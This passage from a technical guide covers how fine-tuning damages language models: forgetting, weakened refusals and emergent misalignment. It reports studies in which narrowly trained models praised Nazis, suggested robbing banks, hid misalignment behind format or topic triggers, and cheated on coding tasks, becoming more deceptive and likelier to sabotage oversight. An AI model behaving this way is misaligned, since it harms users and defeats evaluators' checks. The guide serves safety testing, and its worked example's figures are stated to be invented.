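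Sending a model the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and comparing how often it complies, can reveal this loss. One run with no increase in compliance isn't enough to show that a dataset is safe. Across three runs that differed only in their random seed, compliance rates differed by a median of 5 percentage points, and in one case by 26.

A developer should test false refusals at the same time. If fine-tuning makes a model less likely to refuse requests of any kind, it will answer more harmless questions about "killing" a computer process, which would look like progress on a false-refusal test alone. Sam and colleagues had a judge sort answers to ordinary requests into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals. This also catches a model that has stopped refusing but gives no useful help.

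### Conduct outside the trained task

The most surprising loss is emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. According to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the team found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

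Secure code didn't have this effect. On the original tests, the same insecure code didn't have it either when the user requested it for a security class. This suggested the model was learning from the apparent intent behind the code.

Training on other kinds of bad advice can also make a model broadly misaligned. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers had this effect, while correct answers to the same questions did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Rewarding bad advice in reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training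 Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

#### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The leading explanation is that pretraining teaches a model many characters, and training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that became more active after this training. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

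Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Nadaf removed a small set of persona-related directions from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's activity throughout fine-tuning, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. The model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour being trained, so the method is more useful as evidence than as a fix.

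A related account explains why training doesn't produce an assistant that is bad at only one thing. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes work in which general misalignment was a more stable solution than narrow misalignment and reached a lower loss. If this holds, gradient descent will tend to find the general solution first. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites a rival explanation that doesn't involve characters. Features overlap inside a network, so strengthening one can also strengthen others.

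The role of intent is less certain than it first seemed. In Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model, the first training step on insecure code pushed the model slightly harder towards misalignment than the first step on the same code with an educational purpose. By the end of training, however, the versions trained without the educational purpose gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained with it.

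#### When it occurs, and when tests miss it

Models differ enormously in how easily they become misaligned. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. For each behaviour they calculated

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}},$$

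where $r$ is how often the model shows the behaviour. A rise in deception from 50% to 70% therefore gives a shift of 0.4. Average shifts ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B to 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B. The Qwen result may be partly technical, since LoRA reached the attention parts of only a quarter of that model's layers. Ministral also lost 6.7 points of general ability, so some of its shift could be incompetence.

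Insecure code, the dataset that started this field, had one of the weaker effects. Averaged over the eight models, it produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, though discrimination rose by 0.18 on the researchers' scale. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) similarly notes that in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, insecure code causes broad misalignment only in versions specialised for coding.

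Two models with the same overall rate can also have different faults. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the original questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. In an extreme case reported by Wang and colleagues, a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, yet it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

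Perhaps the most worrying recent result is that misalignment can depend on context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chats. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But a version trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when instructed in the system prompt to write its answers as a Python string.

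The trigger can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, 8.7% of the model's answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none of its answers to someone bored on a road trip.

Training on good data can hide misalignment from the usual tests, whether that data is mixed in or added afterwards. GPT models trained on insecure code still misbehaved in coding contexts after further training on 10,000 helpful and harmless chats. Inoculation prompting also left misalignment that the usual tests miss, so its success on standard questions is weaker evidence of alignment than it appears.

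A useful test is to ask the model open-ended questions unrelated to its training task, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and then to ask them again with details borrowed from the training data. For a model trained on code, that could mean requesting the answer in a code template.

### Whether larger or more broadly trained models hold up better

The evidence conflicts on whether larger models forget less. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model forgot much less than one with 0.5 billion. But *RL's Razor* (2025) found the same trade-off between learning and forgetting at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of size up to 80 billion. *RL's Razor* cites an older study by Luo and colleagues as evidence that larger models forget less, while *Mapping Post-Training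 Forgetting* cites Luo and colleagues for the opposite.

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure losses. If a large model falls from 80% to 72% and a small one from 50% to 45%, the large model has lost more points, but both have lost a tenth of their score.

Larger models don't reliably keep their refusals or good conduct after fine-tuning either. Among the LoRA fine-tunes by Cao and colleagues, the worst version of Qwen3 32B complied with 22% of harmful requests. That is lower than the 34% and 36% for the worst 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions, but still about ten times the rate before fine-tuning. For emergent misalignment, the 4- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models had almost the same average shift, and Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in the comparison, had the second-highest.

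The effect of pretraining breadth is harder to judge, because released models differ in many other ways and none of these experiments varied breadth alone. A broader corpus gives a model more abilities to fall back on, but Vetter and colleagues' results suggest that it also gives the model villains to imitate. Longer pretraining carries a separate risk because it can make the weights more sensitive to later changes. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow training partly predicts which questions it will answer badly afterwards. The starting model therefore matters, but nobody yet knows which kind of pretraining makes it safer.

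### A before-and-after test set

A model's size and reputation are poor predictors of what it will lose in fine-tuning, so the developer has to test it before and after. The tests below cover all four losses.

| What to test | Suitable material | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Existing benchmarks for knowledge, common sense, maths and code, with at least one in another language | Accuracy on each benchmark |
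| Instruction-following | IFEval | Share of instructions followed |
| Variety | 50 or more open-ended prompts, with at least 16 answers to each | Effective number of different answers |
| Refusal | HarmBench, with some disguised requests and prefills | Share of harmful requests answered |
| False refusal | XSTest or OR-Bench-Hard, plus ordinary requests | Share refused fully or partly |
| Unrelated conduct | Open-ended questions, in plain form and with details from the training data | Share of misaligned answers, by type of behaviour |

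Both rounds need the same prompts, sampling settings and judge. Many studies of emergent misalignment have a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and count an answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least about 50. The developer should report incoherent answers separately. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, the share of coherent answers from Qwen3 8B fell by 26.5 percentage points on average, so its misalignment score was based on fewer, possibly unusual answers.

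Small losses are easier to detect when the model answers the same questions before and after fine-tuning. Suppose a model gets about 58% of 500 questions right, and after fine-tuning it fails 20 that it used to pass and passes 8 that it used to fail. Its score has fallen by 2.4 points. If each score came from a separate set of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, and the fall could easily be chance. With the same questions, only the 28 changed answers matter, so the standard error is about $\sqrt{28}/500$, or 1.1 points, and the loss is probably real.

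The developer should decide in advance how much loss is acceptable. Thede and colleagues call a relative fall of 1–5% minor and one of more than 20% catastrophic. These thresholds are reasonable for benchmark scores but would be bad for safety, because a fall in refusals of harmful requests from 99% to 95% would count as minor even though it means five times as many harmful answers.

Refusal tests are worth running early, because a short trial can reveal a problem before the developer pays for the full run. Cao and colleagues saved checkpoints during some of their runs. In those that ended with weaker refusals, compliance with harmful requests typically rose by 22 points over 200 training steps, and 9 of those points came in the first 25 steps.

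If a test shows damage, a second fine-tune can help find the cause. Domingues and colleagues trained matching models on the same prompts with good answers in place of bad ones, and those models showed almost no emergent misalignment. A developer can do the same with carefully checked answers. If only the original version misbehaves, the fault is probably in its answers. If both versions lose refusals or general ability, the training method or the narrowness of the prompts is a more likely cause, and correcting the answers won't fix it.

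## Specialising a model while keeping its general ability

Before-and-after tests reveal damage only once the developer has paid for the training. Careful planning can prevent much of that damage, and developers can sometimes get the specialist behaviour they want without fine-tuning.

### Whether to fine-tune at all

A developer can write a better prompt, retrieve relevant documents and add them to the prompt, or switch to a stronger general model. None of these methods updates the model's weights, so they can't cause forgetting. Prompting is the quickest to try. Retrieval suits facts that change, such as prices or regulations, because editing a document is easier than retraining a model. But retrieval only helps if the model can use the documents, and Wu, Xiao and colleagues' Qwen model was poor at using long ones before they trained it to do so.

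Building a specialist model from scratch is risky, because a general model may still do better in the specialist's own field. In 2023, Bloomberg pretrained BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model, on a corpus that was about half financial text. GPT-4, a general model released at about the same time, did better on several public financial tests.

Fine-tuning an existing model is a much smaller commitment, since the developer can reuse the examples and tests when a better base model appears. It can also improve a model a lot, as it did for Song and colleagues' coding model and on three of the four customer tasks in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a study by the company Baseten. These results are only partial counter-examples to BloombergGPT, because they compare a specialist with its own starting model and not with the best general model available. The developers of DeepSeek-V4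 and K2-Horizon also trained specialists, but each then combined its specialists into one general model.

Fine-tuning barely helped on Baseten's fourth task, which involved leasing, because the untuned models already did well. Within a model family, larger untuned models generally scored higher on all four tasks. It therefore makes sense to test a larger model with a good prompt before collecting training data.

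Compute is rarely the deciding factor in choosing between fine-tuning and a long prompt. Suppose a developer trains for two epochs on 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as reading a prompt, so this uses as much compute as reading 30 million prompt tokens. If fine-tuning removes the need for a 3,000-token prompt, it saves that much compute over 10,000 requests. Writing the examples and testing the result will usually cost much more than the training compute.

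### Fresh examples and repeated passes

Baseten's team ran about 1,000 fine-tunes of Qwen3 and Llama models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, to find good learning rates and batch sizes, and then varied the amount of data and the number of epochs. For the training data, a model drafted each answer, an evaluator built with the customer graded it, and the model revised it until it passed. The same evaluators later judged the fine-tuned models, so a model may have scored well partly because it had learned what the evaluator rewards. IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, was an independent check.

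Adding new examples helped more than repeating the same ones. When the team replaced repeated passes through 5,000 examples with fewer passes through 10,000, the loss on unseen examples fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 lowered it in all 18 comparisons, by 5.9% on average.

With 5,000 examples, that loss was lowest by about two epochs and then rose in every run. The evaluators' scores didn't get worse, so the main reason to stop is the damage to instruction-following. In the customer-support run where Qwen3 8B's IFEval score fell from 0.78 to 0.34, the model lost 5 points in the first two epochs and 39 in the next six, although the team says that most of the erosion comes from fine-tuning itself rather than from extra epochs. On tasks that mainly involved extracting information, IFEval hardly changed with more epochs, though it was already low.

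The learning-rate schedule also matters. In one eight-epoch comparison, the IFEval score fell to 0.15 with a constant learning rate and to 0.39 with a decaying one. Two epochs with a decaying rate is therefore a sensible starting point, at least for data of this kind. More repetition may help when training on long reasoning solutions, as an earlier study found.

### The learning rate and LoRA

In Baseten's experiments, the learning rate that gave the lowest loss on the new task was about $10^{-3}$ for LoRA and $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. These rates worked across a wide range of model sizes, but the best rate for keeping old abilities may be lower.

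Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, trained 1-billion-parameter Llama models to imitate 8-billion-parameter ones on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the average score on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At $5 \times 10^{-5}$, it fell by 11 to 14 points. With one of the two training objectives they tried, the higher rate did not improve accuracy on the new tasks, which was 71–73% at both rates.

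The start of training needs particular care. In the 1-billion-parameter models that Rofin and colleagues studied, the internal representations moved quickly in the first steps and more slowly afterwards. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) offers a possible reason. It derives an upper limit on the forgetting in each step that is proportional to

$$\eta\sqrt{L},$$

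where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ the current training loss. When the loss falls from 4 to 1, the rate can double without raising the limit. A developer can therefore start with small steps and enlarge them as the loss falls.

LoRA's effect on forgetting is more disputed. In Baseten's study, LoRA never reached a lower loss than full fine-tuning in 72 matched comparisons, but it recovered a median of 98% of the loss improvement while training only 3–13% as many parameters. LoRA did as well or better on the evaluators' scores, but it didn't protect instruction-following, as IFEval scores fell by similar amounts with both methods.

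Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, found a clearer advantage for LoRA. They trained Llama 2 7B on coding or maths, then gave it three tests of common sense and science. After training on coding instructions, the model's average score was 50.9% with LoRA at rank 64 (the rank sets the size of the matrices LoRA adds) and 41.4% with full fine-tuning. The rank-64 model also learned less about coding, but at rank 256 LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning and still forgot less. After training on maths instructions, the scores were nearly equal, at 56.7% with LoRA at rank 256 and 55.9% with full fine-tuning.

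Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers choose the learning rate. Biderman and colleagues used the rate at which each method learned best. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, reproduced their pattern that way, then compared the methods over a range of rates. For every LoRA model, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. A developer can make full fine-tuning change the model less by lowering the learning rate. However, Liu, Wang and Zhang's 7-billion-parameter experiment used maths data, where Biderman and colleagues had found full fine-tuning slightly better. For coding, where LoRA's advantage had been largest, they tested only the small GPT-2.

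This doesn't explain Baseten's result, because that team also chose one learning rate for each method. The type of test is a more likely reason, because answering common-sense questions and following precise instructions are different abilities. Other comparisons are mixed too. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new data equally well, but could forget more at high learning rates. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) found that the two methods caused roughly equal forgetting in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned the same amount with each.

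LoRA is still a good default because it needs less memory than full fine-tuning and usually learns nearly as much in instruction tuning. Of the six adapter methods in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026), LoRA caused the least forgetting in nine of 12 settings. Developers who use LoRA still need to try several learning rates and compare models that do equally well on the new task.

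### How much earlier data to replay

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how much earlier training data a developer needs to replay during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, with 0–5% pretraining data in the mix. The pretraining loss after fine-tuning followed

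$$L_{\text{pt}} = L_{\text{pt}}^0 + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)N\big)^{\alpha}} + E.$$

$L_{\text{pt}}^0$ is the pretraining loss before fine-tuning, $D$ is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, $N$ is the number of parameters and $p$ is the share of pretraining data in the mix. The constants $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the kind of text. A larger model forgets less, but more fine-tuning data increases forgetting because the model trains for longer before it starts to overfit.

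For legal text, the fitted constants are $A = 596$, $B = 263$, $E = 0.06$, $\alpha = 0.78$ and $\beta = 0.36$. With 30 million fine-tuning tokens, the law gives these increases in pretraining loss:

| Pretraining data in the mix | 41 million parameters | 1.27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Replay can't remove the last 0.06. Bethune and colleagues attribute that part to the learning rate, which is higher in fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining and so undoes some of the benefit of the earlier decay.

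Replay helps most when the new text is unlike the pretraining data. A 1% share of pretraining data cuts the middle term of the formula by about half for Wikipedia articles, 63% for legal text and 96% for mathematics problems. Replay had little effect on how well the models learned the new text, though it sometimes helped. A small amount is enough, and one run reached its best result after using only about 600,000 pretraining tokens.

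The 1% rule is less useful for a large chat model. For an 8-billion-parameter model and 5 million tokens of legal text, extending the law gives a middle term of only 0.003, so replaying web text would hardly matter. Yet models of that size can lose much of their ability to follow instructions and many of their refusals. They learned those behaviours mainly in post-training, and ordinary web text contains few examples of them. The replayed data therefore also has to include conversations and refusals.

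The source of the replayed answers also matters. Fine-tuning on Alpaca's ordinary instructions weakened refusals in every model in Cao and colleagues' main experiment, so adding a public instruction dataset as replay could do harm. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes giving earlier prompts to the latest version of the model and training on the answers that score well. Training on low-scoring answers worked worse than ordinary replay, so the filtering matters. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) takes a similar approach to safety. The researchers had their models write new responses to 5% of the safety prompts and added these responses to maths training, which further reduced forgetting.

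A developer who also controls pretraining can include some of the specialist data at that stage, and Feng and colleagues found that replay can add to the benefit.

### Training on the model's own answers

Replaying a model's own answers resembles on-policy reinforcement learning, where the model trains on answers it has just written. *RL's Razor* compares reinforcement learning with SFT on maths, science and tool use, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and dozens of settings for each method. Reinforcement learning improved the model at a new task while leaving its scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by losing more of the model's old abilities.

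Suppose, for example, that a question has two correct answers, and the original model gives the first 60% of the time, the second 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Reinforcement learning can remove the wrong answers and keep the ratio between the correct ones, so that the model gives the first 86% of the time and the second 14%. SFT on examples that always use the second answer drives the first towards zero. The KL divergence between the new answers and the original model's is $-\ln 0.7 = 0.36$ with reinforcement learning and $-\ln 0.1 = 2.3$ with SFT. The paper proves, for a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning finds the fully correct solution with the smallest divergence from the starting model.

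A version of reinforcement learning that used only the model's correct answers caused as little forgetting as the full method, while an offline method that also trained on wrong answers from another model behaved like SFT. Learning from mistakes therefore does not explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. If the original model sometimes succeeds and a program can check its answers, a developer can therefore get much of the benefit by repeatedly sampling answers, keeping the correct ones and fine-tuning on them. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of a 3-billion-parameter model's internal circuits than SFT did, but that the model adapted more slowly.

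Piskorz and colleagues dispute how much the source of the answers matters. They trained a small model to match a teacher's token probabilities, either on the small model's own answers or on the teacher's. Across a range of learning rates on an arithmetic task, training on the teacher's answers caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every comparison. They argue that earlier comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning changed several things at once.

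The two results may be compatible. The teachers came from the same model family as the students, so their answers may have been fairly close to what the students would have written. *RL's Razor* includes an image-labelling test in which SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning, because the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the original model's. On both accounts, fixed data can be safe if it doesn't move the model far from its usual answers.

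Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, point out that a problem the model solves on every attempt gives no training signal. Updates for other problems can then weaken that skill, and if the model stops finding correct answers, it has no successes to relearn from. The team collected successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and used them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. On maths, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 52% of problems within 64 attempts after training in the original order, and 59% after training in shuffled order. During reinforcement learning itself, replaying earlier successes reduced the forgetting.

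### Penalties and weight averaging

A developer can also penalise a model directly for moving too far from the original:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies to changes in the model's answers, whereas older methods penalise changes in its weights.

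*RL's Razor* provides evidence for penalising changes in a model's answers rather than changes in its weights. In its image-labelling test, KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change explained 34–58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. Two models whose weights change by the same amount can forget very different amounts, because some weights matter far more than others.

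Penalties on the weights can still help if they take this into account. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) describes a LoRA penalty that is stronger on changes likely to damage old abilities. The penalty reduced forgetting by about 4 percentage points, though strong settings made the model learn less or learn more slowly. Any fixed penalty involves this trade-off. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) replaces a fixed reference with an intermediate target that moves during training, which limits how far the model's answers change in each round.

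Weight averaging needs no further training. The developer takes the original weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$ and tests a mixture,

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_0 + \lambda\,\theta_1.$$

For LoRA, this means multiplying the adapter's update by $\lambda$. Suppose the original model is at the lowest point of the old loss, the fine-tuned model is at the lowest point of the new loss, and both losses curve like parabolas in between. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the model keeps 75% of the gain on the new task and has 25% of the damage to the old one. At $\lambda = 0.8$, it keeps 96% of the gain and has 64% of the damage.

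Real losses are less regular, and mixing two good models can produce a bad one. Refusals also may not return in proportion to $\lambda$. But trying four or five values of $\lambda$ takes only the compute for testing, so it is worth doing before another training run.

### A worked plan

Suppose a law firm wants an 8-billion-parameter chat model to answer questions about contracts. The numbers in this example are assumed, except the learning rates and LoRA rank, which come from Baseten's study.

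1. The firm tries the alternatives on 300 real questions. With a good prompt and retrieved clauses, the original model answers 61% correctly. A stronger general model answers 80% correctly, but the firm can't send client documents to the company that runs it. The firm decides to fine-tune, and to release the result only if it answers at least 75% correctly.
2. It collects 5,000 training examples and sets aside another 300 questions, from different clients, for a final check.
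3. It adds 556 replay examples, which make up 10% of the mix. Half are general requests in several languages, a quarter are harmful requests and a quarter are harmless requests that resemble them. The original model writes the answers, and staff remove the bad ones. A 1% share would be only 51 examples, too few to cover all of these.
4. It trains for two epochs with a decaying learning rate. With 16 examples in each batch, that is about 700 updates. It tries LoRA at rank 64 with rates of $10^{-4}$, $3 \times 10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$, and full fine-tuning with rates of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ and $3 \times 10^{-5}$. The highest rate for each method is the one that gave Baseten the lowest loss.
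5. It runs the tests for all four kinds of damage on every model, and rejects any model that misses a single limit.

The firm sets the limits before training. The table shows invented results for two of the six runs.

| Test | Original model | Limit for release | LoRA at $10^{-3}$ | LoRA at $3 \times 10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract questions answered correctly | 61% | At least 75% | 82% | 79% |
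| General benchmarks | 70% | At least 68% | 67% | 69% |
| French benchmark | 64% | At least 62% | 58% | 63% |
| IFEval | 78% | At least 75% | 70% | 76% |
| Effective number of different answers | 5.0 | At least 4.0 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Harmful requests answered | 2% | At most 3% | 11% | 5% |
| Harmless lookalikes refused | 8% | At most 10% | 5% | 7% |
| Misaligned answers to 300 unrelated questions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

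The model trained at the higher rate is best at contracts but fails five of the other tests. The one trained at the lower rate fails only the test on harmful requests, but that still rules out its release, because being better at contract law doesn't make up for helping more people commit fraud.

The firm first scales down the adapter from the lower-rate run. At $\lambda = 0.8$, the model answers 77% of the contract questions correctly but still complies with 4% of harmful requests. The firm then doubles the number of harmful requests and harmless lookalikes in the replay data and trains again at the lower rate. This time the model answers 78% of contract questions correctly, complies with 2% of harmful requests and stays within every other limit.

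The winning model's scores are probably a little too high because the firm compared several models on the same questions. So it runs the final check with the 300 questions it set aside and a new set of safety prompts. It tests the exact weights it plans to release, since another run with the same settings but a different random seed could refuse noticeably fewer harmful requests. If the model misses a limit in this check, the firm should keep using the original model with retrieval while it collects better data.
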